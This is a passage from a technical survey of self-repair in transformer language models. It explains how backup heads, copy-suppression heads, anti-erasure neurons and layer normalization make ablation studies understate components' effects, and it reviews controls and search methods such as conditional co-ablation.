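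This unevenness makes percentages misleading. Suppose a head adds 0.01 to a token's logit, and the logit rises by 0.05 when the head is ablated. Self-repair is 0.06, or 600% of the direct effect, and a few such tokens can distort an average. To compute percentages, Rushing and Nanda used only the top 2% of tokens and limited every value to between 0% and 100%. Even then, an average of 30% could mean that each token recovered about 30% of its loss, or that 30% of tokens recovered all of it and the rest none. They treat their percentages as a sign of direction rather than a precise measurement. A claim about how much a model repairs is much more useful if it gives the amounts in logits and shows how they vary across tokens.

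### Can circuit discovery survive this?

Rushing and Nanda think a circuit search can mostly still find the important components despite self-repair. The search only has to determine whether a component belongs in the circuit, and the importance of components is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few matter enormously and most hardly matter. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit and a typical head adds 0.02. If later components make up for 70% of the loss when the important head is ablated, the logit still falls by 0.6, thirty times what the typical head contributes. The search would still find the important head, though it would underestimate the head's effect.

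This is a good argument for the largest components, but it depends on repair being incomplete and fairly even across components. Suppose two heads each add 0.3, and later components repair 20% of the loss from ablating one and 80% of the loss from ablating the other. The measured effects are then 0.24 and 0.06, so a cutoff of 0.1 would keep the first head and discard the second, although they contributed equally. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that borderline components may be misclassified for this reason, and that repair can be complete or even excessive on some narrow sets of prompts.

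The second exception is important because circuit researchers nearly always work with narrow sets of prompts. The evidence that repair is incomplete comes from ordinary text, whereas in the IOI task, ablating all three name movers reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5%. The heavy-tail argument is also about finding important components, but someone who claims that removing a circuit removes a behavior has to know how much of the behavior is left. An underestimate by a factor of three is then a serious error.

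### Larger models repaired less

The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured it on the IOI task in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. These models suit the comparison because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. The team zero-ablated heads that raise the score of the correct name, and compared the direct contribution this removed with the fall in the logit difference.

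Their first comparison removed the ten strongest heads from each model. Changes in later components made up for about 80% of the loss in the smallest model and about 29% in the largest. But the ten heads contributed between 1.3 and 3.7 logits depending on the model, so the ablations did not do equal damage. The team therefore adjusted the ablations to remove about 0.8 logits from each model, made all their choices using one set of prompts, and measured the results on 2,000 new ones. The repaired share in the last column can be calculated from the other two columns.

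| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the model favored the right name slightly more after the ablation than before. The three small models overcorrected, and the three large ones did not come close to full repair. Most of the change occurred between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The pattern doesn't seem to depend on switching heads off completely. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the heads' weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest. In OPT, another model family, the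 share rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

If this held for much larger models, ablation would be more trustworthy in the models people most want to understand. However, the evidence comes from one task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also reports a result that seems to point the other way. Induction heads continue a repeated passage by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of seeing a passage repeated, and the smallest losses were in two of the larger models, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large.

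The two results may not conflict. Five heads are a tiny fraction of the 720 in GPT-2 large, and removing the same number of heads from every model doesn't remove the same contribution, as Gupta and colleagues found with their ten. A small total effect could also reflect ordinary redundancy instead of compensation, since other induction heads may have been doing the same work all along, without contributing any more after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired.

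### What the measure misses

These studies measure only the repair of *direct* effects, so their measure is a poor guide to components such as the S-inhibition heads, which matter only because the name movers use their signal. Ablating these heads does far more damage than their direct effect predicts, so the formula gives a negative number, which is classed as breakage. If another head supplied half of the missing signal, the damage would be smaller, but the number would still be negative and would not show the partial repair.

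The early layers are full of components like this, so low measured repair there is weak evidence of how replaceable they are. McGrath and colleagues couldn't tell whether the later attention layer in their experiments replaced only the lost push toward the answer, or also the features the ablated layer would have supplied to the rest of the model. They suggested that ablating several layers together might settle this.

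Searches for compensating components can similarly miss those far from the output. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that the further a component is from the output, the less reliably its direct effect indicates its role. They argue that this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

Adding up the responses can also hide some of them. In Pythia-12B, the changes in the surviving attention heads (leaving out two that lower the score of whatever name the model is about to predict) summed to only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the most helpful heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that they could not respond, the fall in the logit difference grew by 0.30, from 0.58 to 0.88. Gupta and colleagues think that helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel in the total, but have not tested this.

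Finally, the measurements so far cover only the score of a single token. Refusing a request or telling a lie takes many tokens, and each one the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. An ablation could leave the first word of a refusal intact but change the advice that follows, or it could change the first word and the model might still refuse a sentence later. The formulas don't cover either case, because a component has a direct effect only on the token predicted at its own position. Researchers can still count how often the ablated model produces the whole behavior, but this measures a total effect, and there is no direct effect to compare it with.

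### Controls for the ablation itself

A measurement of self-repair also needs a comparison. One of the best checks is to hold the heads that responded to the ablation at their outputs from the intact model. This tests whether their response protected the answer, rather than inferring it from a sum. Gupta and colleagues did the same to heads that had responded little, to separate the effect of losing the response from the effect of freezing heads in general.

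Another common control is to ablate a random set of components of the same size. The random set must not overlap with the components under test, which can be difficult to ensure when the circuit is large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* describes a group of 443 heads, out of 1,024, in Pythia-2.8B. Ablating the group destroyed 97.1% of the benefit from repetition. Ablating a random control set with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed 90.5%, but the group was so large that the control set shared 222 heads with it. This overlap made the group look little more important than a random set. Ablating a set of the same size drawn only from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%.

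Even with a well-chosen control set, the damage could come from losing information or just from disturbing the residual stream at a sensitive point. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a control to distinguish the two. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which read the patches of an image in sequence and carry forward a running summary. Replacing a block's output with its average amounts to adding a particular vector to the residual stream. For the control, Kousar and Zia shuffled the entries of that vector before adding it, so the disturbance had the same size and entered at the same place but was unrelated to what the block had computed.

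The experiment compared the true ablation with the shuffled control on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, averaging the control over ten shuffles. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, while the shuffled control lowered it by 1.3. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the effects of the true ablation and the control were within about 0.05 points of each other. A standard ablation study would have ranked the blocks by importance, but the ranking would mostly have reflected where the residual stream was fragile.

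The control can detect effects that depend on content. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, some true ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their controls. A large gap was less likely in MambaVision, where removing a block did only 0.34 points of damage on average. As a share of that damage, the part that depended on content was about as large as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier.

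### How far the effect extends

Removing MambaVision's six attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. Researchers often interpret an excess like this as a sign of compensation, as with the name movers and their backups. But some excess can arise without compensation, because disturbances that are each too small to affect accuracy may together change the model's answer.

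Kousar and Zia therefore disturbed all six blocks with shuffled vectors, using the same shuffle for every block within a stage of the network so that the disturbances still lined up with each other. Performance fell by 7.8 points, which was 2.5 times the sum of the drops when each block was disturbed separately. Some of the excess in the true ablation would have occurred with any disturbances of that size, but most of it depended on what the blocks had computed. When they ran the same check on the four pairs of blocks with the largest excess, only one pair's ablation did significantly more damage than its control.

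These results show that groups of blocks matter far more than tests of single blocks suggest. They are weaker evidence of self-repair, because Kousar and Zia did not measure how the surviving blocks' contributions changed. Their control would still be worth adding to studies of language models, and Kousar and Zia suggest using it in automated circuit searches before discarding a component.

In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) looked for recovery more directly, in six transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model receives a table in which some rows have labels, such as whether a bank customer closed their account, and predicts the labels of the other rows without further training. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn the model's state at that layer into a prediction. They could then skip a layer and measure how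 good the predictions were at each later layer.

Decoding predictions after individual layers separates repair from redundancy better than the final output can. If the skipped layer was unnecessary, the predictions should hardly get worse at any later layer. If later layers repair the damage, the predictions should get worse right after the skipped layer and then improve. Balef and colleagues saw this drop and recovery after skipping many of the middle and later layers, across 49 two-label classification datasets and again on tasks with more than two labels or with numerical answers. Most of the models did not recover from losing the first layer. Part of the initial drop may be an artifact, because the researchers had trained each decoder on states from the intact model, not on the unusual states that follow a skipped layer.

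Balef and colleagues also found that tabular models cope with swapped layers considerably worse than language models do. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) counts a language model's ability to cope with such swaps as self-repair. A model can therefore recover well from one kind of damage and badly from another, even when both involve the same layers.

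## Finding out what does the compensating

The amount of self-repair doesn't show what caused it, which matters for any claim about a circuit. The model has a second route to the answer if another head compensated, but not if the final normalization only scaled up what was left.

Gupta and colleagues separate some of the sources on the IOI task. They start with the direct contribution that an ablation removes and subtract everything that offset the loss:

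fall in logit difference = contribution removed − released suppression − backup response − normalization

Some heads normally push against the right name, and released suppression is how much less they push after the ablation. The backup response is the net change in the direct contributions of all the other surviving heads and MLP layers. The last term is the effect of the final normalization.

Ablating the ten heads that contributed most to the right name in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression supplied 0.32 logits and the backup response 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. With twenty or more heads ablated, the backup response was at least twice the released suppression. But the backup response includes both heads that took over the copying and MLP neurons that cancelled less of the answer's score than before the ablation.

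### The final normalization

The final normalization divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. A head with a large direct effect on the right token often writes in roughly the same direction as other components, because they all raise that token's score. Removing the head's output therefore tends to shrink the stream. Substituting an output from unrelated text doesn't restore the lost size, because that output rarely points the same way. The model then divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution to the logits grows.

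Rushing and Nanda work out the effect for a head in the last layer of a model that runs attention and MLPs in parallel, where only the normalization comes after the head. They write S for the scaling factor in the intact run and S′ for the factor after the ablation:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

The logit is the dot product of the residual stream with the token's vector, divided by S. The ablation changes the stream only by the change in the head's output, but it also changes the divisor from S to S′. Changing the divisor multiplies both the original logit and the head's lost contribution by S/S′.

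Suppose that S/S′ is 1.02, the original logit is 15, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15, or +0.30. The second is 1.02 × −0.5, or −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale repairs 0.29, more than half of the loss. The effect is this large because the rescaling applies to the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution.

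This is another reason to prefer the logit difference as a metric, because the rescaling then acts only on the gap between two tokens. In the IOI task the gap averages 3.56, so the same 2% change would add back about 0.07. Gupta and colleagues measured the logit difference in GPT-2 XL and found that normalization never repaired more than 0.21 logits. It slightly increased the damage once they had ablated more than about 140 heads.

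The shrinkage is common. Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The scaling factor fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head itself had been raising it. Only the normalization could have caused this, since no other component came after the head.

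Across several models, they estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. This is another of their capped averages, so it is only a rough guide. They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

A researcher can easily detect normalization repair by repeating the ablation with the scaling factor frozen at its value from the intact run and comparing the two results. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the scaling factor or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream the most.

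Repair by normalization is the least worrying kind for a claim about a circuit, because multiplying two tokens' scores by the same positive number can't change which is higher. If the surviving components favor "John", rescaling makes the model favor "John" more strongly. So normalization can make an important head look unimportant, but it can't restore the right answer if the surviving components no longer favor it.

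### Heads that stop pushing back

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers in GPT-2 small hedge the model's predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

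Few components of any language model have been explained as thoroughly as this head, and part of the evidence comes from its weights. For 96% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a prediction of the token matches that same token more strongly than any other when the head computes where to attend. For 85% of tokens, the token is among the ten whose scores the head lowers most when it attends to that token. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary text.

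In the IOI task, the name movers raise the score of "Mary", and head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers that score. When a researcher ablates the name movers, head 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after this ablation. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total increase.

Suppression heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a token's score, less of the prediction is left for head 11.10 to suppress. Ablating 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 suppress more. As a result, an experiment that ablates only one of them underestimates how much that head was suppressing.

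To detect released suppression, a researcher can look for heads whose direct effect on the answer is negative in the intact run and less negative after the ablation. The total suppression in the intact run is a rough ceiling on how much can be released. In GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads lowered the answer's logit by 0.41, and the ten-head ablation released 0.32 of this. A head can exceed the ceiling if it starts to favor the answer, as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small did after opposing the right name in the intact run. This could happen if the head attended to "John" instead and lowered that name's score.

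Released suppression also helps explain why larger Pythia models repaired less. Gupta and colleagues found that suppressing heads reduced the intact model's preference for the right name by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model but only 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so the larger model had less suppression to release. For ablations that removed half a logit, release made up for about 73% of the loss in the smaller model and a little over 10% in the larger one.

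In this kind of repair, the name movers raise the score of "Mary" and also cause other heads to lower it. Ablating the name movers removes both effects, so the score falls only a little, without the model finding the answer another way. This small drop accurately measures how much the model's output depended on the name movers, but it badly understates how much they directly raised the score. A circuit account that includes the name movers but omits the heads that lower the score will predict too large a drop.

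### Neurons that stop cancelling

MLP neurons can do something similar. McGrath and colleagues call it erasure when a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote, and Rushing and Nanda call the loss of that cancellation anti-erasure. In their example, an early component adds x to a token's logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later one may have nothing left to cancel, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. The formula from the previous section then gives 0.7x of self-repair, although nothing has replaced the missing component.

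This works only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If both instead respond to a third component further upstream, the later one would still add −0.7x after the ablation, and the logit would fall by the full x.

McGrath and colleagues had seen erasure in whole MLP layers. To find out which neurons were responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They took the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most and picked out the neuron that repaired the most on each token. Most of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the ablation. The selection method guarantees that the neurons' contributions went up, but not that they started below zero.

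On the same tokens, the layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's score in the intact model. Someone who looked only at the layer's total would see a positive effect growing larger and could easily mistake the layer for a backup. Detecting anti-erasure requires comparing the direct effects of individual neurons before and after the ablation.

A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in the 7-billion-parameter Llama, the top neuron of the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. But which neurons compensated most varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in a layer changed slightly, some up and some down, and that much of this change cancelled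 out. In Llama, typically only the top-ranked neuron was an erasure neuron, so anti-erasure is only part of what MLP layers do after an ablation.

Like released suppression, it hides a component's contribution without providing a second route. But it is harder to include in a circuit account because the neurons involved depend on the prompt, so a list compiled from one set of sentences may be wrong for another.

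### Heads that take over

Backup heads, by contrast, can do what the ablated heads did. In the IOI task, ablating the name movers doesn't remove the names or the S-inhibition heads' signal about which name to avoid, so a later head that can use the same information can copy "Mary" to the output.

But these later heads contribute little in the intact model, even though they could use the same information there. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head that performs a task also writes something that makes later heads less likely to repeat it. Without that output, the next head that can perform the task does so.

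They give several pieces of evidence. On a wider range of text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names in the intact model, so they can do it. They also start copying names if a researcher gives them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, which amounts to deleting everything in between. Some heads also respond to their own output in the way the suggestion requires. When Rushing and Nanda multiplied the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium by three and added it to the head's input, the head's direct effect fell, and larger multiples reduced it further.

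McDougall and colleagues found a more specific link in the weights of GPT-2 small. When a name mover copies a name, its output makes the backup heads attend less to that name and the negative heads attend more. Ablating the name movers reverses both effects, so the backup heads copy "Mary" more and the negative heads suppress it less. Both changes increase the logit difference.

It isn't clear which part of the name movers' output the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed only the part that raises the score of "Mary" from what the later heads used to decide where to attend. Most backup heads' contributions hardly changed, so some other part of the output must be holding them back. The removed part explained the negative heads' behavior better, though not completely.

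A researcher can look for this kind of repair by checking for heads that attend more to the answer after the ablation and whose direct effect rises from near zero. Checking attention is useful because the direct effect of a head that had been suppressing the answer can also rise. To confirm that the heads found this way preserved the answer, the researcher then has to prevent them from responding to the ablation.

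This kind of repair is the most serious problem for claims about a circuit, because a head that takes over is part of another route to the behavior. The explanation also suggests that some components are harder to back up than others. Name movers and their backups both depend on the signal from the S-inhibition heads, so ablating those heads should weaken both.

### Recruited by the damage or already at work?

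Ahmad and colleagues argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components already oppose the ablated one in the intact model, and that ablation only releases that opposition. In their view, it is mostly wrong to picture these components as sitting idle until something breaks, as words like "backup" suggest.

An ordinary ablation can't show whether a compensating component switches on at a threshold or responds gradually. It gives only two measurements, one with the target component intact and one with it ablated, and both kinds of compensation could produce the same two numbers. Ahmad and colleagues therefore weakened the signal step by step.

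They studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model had to judge whether a factual statement was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model, the team found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that much of the verdict depended on. Replacing the core's activation with the one it had on the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53% to 57%.

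The dose, λ, describes how much of the core's normal signal remains. At λ = +1 the core has its usual activation. At λ = −1 it has the activation from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between, where it carries no information about which statement the model is reading. If the two activations are a and a′, with midpoint m, then setting the core to any value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ (a′ − a)

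Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, so setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives λ = 2 × 3 ÷ (1 − 5) = −1.5. Zero ablation would then remove the signal and also push the neuron below its value on the false statement. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose varies from pair to pair. With resample ablation, it also depends on which text the researcher happens to draw. The paper therefore calls every ablation a dose, usually one the researcher hasn't chosen.

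At each dose, the team measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, processed under the matching dose, and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. They call this quantity E. A positive E means that the component supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They found that E roughly follows a straight line:

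E = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope. A component with a positive γ passes the core's signal along and is called a relay. A component with a negative γ contributes less as the core's signal gets stronger and is called a counterweight.

One neuron in Qwen's last layer is an example of a counterweight. On true statements, its own term is −1.78 and its slope is −1.16.

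| Dose | State of the core | Contribution predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | normal | −2.94 |
| 0 | no true/false signal | −1.78 |
| −1 | reversed | −0.62 |

The neuron makes the right verdict less likely at all three doses. Removing the core's signal weakens this effect by 1.16 logits but does not eliminate it. An ablation study would record the change as compensation, although nothing has taken over the core's role.

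The team tested 81 such components, chosen because their weights raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsehood. For 68 of them, the slope was reliably different from zero, and of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. The weights also gave some indication of which components would respond. The slope tended to be steeper when the core's output more closely matched what the component reads from the residual stream, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

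They then repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the heads they tested come late enough for the core to affect them. Seven of these followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times the next steepest. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response that became straight when they included 10.7 in the core. This fits the evidence that the two heads compensate for each other.

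Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation". Ahmad and colleagues reply that it does have one. They make a good case that components don't typically switch on at a threshold, but their straight-line fit makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The doses they held back for testing all lay between doses they had already used, and both a curve and simple interpolation predicted them better than the line did. They acknowledge that this shows the response is smooth, but not that it is linear. Each point is also an average over hundreds of statement pairs, so the response would look smooth even if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

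The account works best for suppressors. Most of the true/false counterweights opposed the right verdict in the intact model, so it is fair to say that ablation released something already there. The account is less convincing for backup heads. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more when the name movers contribute less, and Wang and colleagues picked the backup heads because they did this. Even name mover 10.0, which supports the right answer in the intact model, has a negative slope. The three heads with the shallowest slopes, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, are the backups that most resemble ordinary name movers, and the team couldn't distinguish two of those slopes from zero.

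Components that respond to ablation in the same way can also work by different mechanisms. A head that suppresses copied words, a neuron that cancels part of an earlier output, and a head that can copy names could all have negative slopes. Only the last would give the model a second way to produce the answer, so someone judging a circuit still needs to know which one is responding.

Ahmad and colleagues checked the most prominent counterweight in each of three models and found that rescaling from normalization could explain at most 4.5% of its response. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which concerns the logit of a single token, while the 4.5% concerns how much one component's effect on the gap between "true" and "false" changed. At large enough doses, all three counterweights also switched from opposition to support, which rescaling can't cause.

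The law has a narrow scope. The main experiments cover one true/false task and one position in the text, where the model gives its verdict. The line holds only between λ = −1 and λ = +1, and beyond −1 the responses level off. Many ordinary ablations fall outside that range. Mean-ablating head 9.6 in the IOI task fell outside it for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

The two views may be partly compatible. Ablation doesn't change a model's weights, so in one sense every response to it was already built in. If the usual ablations apply a different dose on every prompt, some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found may come from the ablation instead of the model. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this on ordinary text, where most passages have no obvious partner for calculating a dose. On tasks where prompts do have partners, researchers can test several doses to see whether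 compensation builds up gradually, which is more informative than a single ablation whichever view is right.

### Why models have this property

McGrath and colleagues point out that nobody deletes heads from a language model in normal use, so a head that contributes only after a deletion looks like a waste of parameters. Suppression is less puzzling because it is useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more overconfident. They don't know why such heads form. The heads might limit the loss from confident mistakes, or they might correct earlier heads that copy words too readily.

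In a related proposal, Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot in their preference for the right name and later heads correct this, while large models need less correction. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference peaks before the last layer and then falls, while in the two largest it is highest at the output. In the models they followed through training, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together, which fits the idea but doesn't show that one causes the other. If the idea is right, released suppression is a side effect of a correction that is useful for other reasons.

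Backup heads are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues guessed that they result from dropout, but dropout can't be required, because the Hydra effect appeared in a model trained without it. Dropout might still strengthen the effect. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But the difference may not be due to dropout, because Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in other ways, such as using separate matrices to encode tokens and to score them.

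McGrath and colleagues suggest "natural dropout" as an alternative explanation. Training adjusts all of a model's weights in small steps, and some steps may accidentally break a component. A model with backups would lose less when this happened, so training might favor backups even without deliberate dropout. They present this as a conjecture and give no evidence that training breaks components often enough to matter.

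Rushing and Nanda prefer a hypothesis called iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. Many heads can do similar work, so if one is missing, a later head can correct the error. This would explain why backup heads can copy names and why some heads do less when they receive their own output.

Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. Induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired. In the IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads prepare a signal for name movers. These are different steps, so a series of improved drafts describes them poorly. Some heads also do more when they receive their own output. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be too basic or too resource-intensive for several heads to share, in which case the hypothesis would apply to only part of what a model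 does.

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) offer a more recent explanation, based on the several levels of structure in training text. An article's subject influences what each paragraph is about, which in turn influences the words, so separate paragraphs give separate evidence about the same subject. They argue that training produces different parts of the model to gather this evidence, and that these parts are partly redundant because they all help to identify the same subject.

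Their proof also assumes that training one of these parts interferes little with training the others, and that additional evidence has diminishing returns. They conclude that ablating one part leaves the right token's average score at least as high as before. Most measurements don't support a conclusion this strong, since repair in large models is usually incomplete. Diminishing returns alone would reduce the drop in score but not eliminate it.

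To test the idea, they trained identical small transformers on two kinds of artificial data with similar surface statistics, only one of which had a hidden variable linking the segments of each sequence. Compensation for ablated heads was much stronger in the models trained on linked data and close to zero in the others. When they ablated whole layers, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both extra assumptions also held in the models trained on unlinked data, so meeting them isn't enough to produce the effect.

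A larger experiment gave a similar result. A model trained on text from an artificial grammar showed more compensation than OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural language, while a model trained on sequences with only short-range patterns showed none. But the data without hierarchy also had no long-range patterns, so the experiments don't show whether compensation depends on hierarchy specifically or on long-range structure of any kind.

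Models can also tolerate damaged inputs without having been trained on them. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When they corrupted 40% of the numbers in new sequences, the larger model still gave the right continuation about half the time. Ablating heads in a single layer, even all eight, made little difference to this accuracy on average.

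Garg and Beck describe recovery from corrupted inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it. A long arithmetic sequence contains its rule many times over, so a model can lose many of the numbers and still have enough information to continue, without any head taking over from another. The result does show that a network can tolerate a kind of damage that was absent from its training, which makes it less surprising that self-repair appears in models trained without dropout. Further training on sequences with half of their numbers corrupted still helped. The larger model could then tolerate 90% corruption at the same accuracy, and it did almost as well as before on clean sequences.

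## Searching for backups that single ablations miss

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers because they already suspected that the circuit contained spare copies. A researcher without that suspicion has to search for backups among components that seem to do nothing.

### Why a dormant backup is hard to find

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always separate a backup from an irrelevant component. Their proof uses a small imaginary model that pushes its logits toward the right answer by an amount

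push = q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 once it is ablated. The backup's activation, b, is 1 unless the backup is ablated. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1 but doesn't affect the answer. While q is 1, the term containing b is zero, so ablating the backup changes nothing, and neither does ablating n. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a component, are zero for both. With the primary set ablated, q is 0 and the push equals b, so the answer depends entirely on the backup and still not on n.

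The proof covers any score based on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. It doesn't cover other facts about the intact model, such as where a head attends or what its weights would copy, and some of these are useful for finding backups. It also assumes that the backup is completely dormant before the ablation, whereas the IOI backups already contribute a little.

Researchers can instead ablate components in combination, but the number of combinations grows very fast. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The name movers and documented backups together number eleven, and there are about 9 quadrillion ways to choose eleven heads. Testing every pair is still feasible in a model this small. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and 178 million triples, and including neurons would add many more combinations.

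### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this search by having the researcher supply the primary set. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), then looks for components that matter more once that set is gone:

1. Choose the primary set S, such as the three name movers.
2. Run the intact model and record the logits of the whole vocabulary at the position where the answer is due.
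3. Ablate each remaining head alone and record how the logits change.
4. Ablate S and record the logits again. These are the new baseline.
5. With S still ablated, ablate each remaining head in turn and record how the logits change from the new baseline.
6. Rank the heads by how much larger their effect was in step 5 than in step 3.

For a head u, the score is

score of u = E(effect of u with S ablated) − E(effect of u in the intact model)

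E is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gave it. A uniform shift in all the logits doesn't affect E, and tokens the model would hardly ever choose have little effect on it. Suppose the intact model is evenly split between two words, and ablating a head raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. E is then 0.01. If the changes grow to 0.5 in each direction when S is also ablated, E is 0.25 and the head scores 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. A head whose ablation changes the logits by 0.5 whether or not S is ablated scores zero, however important it is.

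The score can also be interpreted in terms of interactions. Two heads interact if ablating both changes the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. If ablating A alone lowers a logit by 0.1, ablating u alone doesn't change it, and ablating both lowers it by 0.4, the interaction is 0.3. Larger groups can also have interactions that the pairs don't explain. With three name movers, u can take part in seven interactions: three pairs, three triples and one involving all four heads.

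The effect of ablating S and u together includes every interaction among the four heads. Subtracting the effect of ablating S alone removes the interactions that don't involve u. Subtracting u's own effect then leaves the seven interactions between u and the heads in S. CoAx therefore gives their total without measuring each one separately. Separate measurements would take many more runs as S grew, since ten heads in S would mean 1,023 interactions.

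However, interactions in opposite directions can cancel in the total. The score also compares only the sizes of the two effects, so a head that switches from opposing the right answer to supporting it equally strongly can score zero, even though a researcher would want to know about that switch.

CoAx takes little compute. For the name movers, testing the 141 candidates takes 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the intact one. This took about six seconds for GPT-2 small on one graphics processor, and scoring the 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama took six minutes.

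### Recovering the name movers' backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidate heads. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. Random ranking would give 0.5.

| Score for each head | State of the name movers | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating it | intact | 0.603 |
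| Best gradient-based estimate of its effect | intact | 0.665 |
| How closely the size of its output tracks that of the name movers' outputs | intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | intact | 0.96 |
| Effect of ablating it | ablated | 0.758 |
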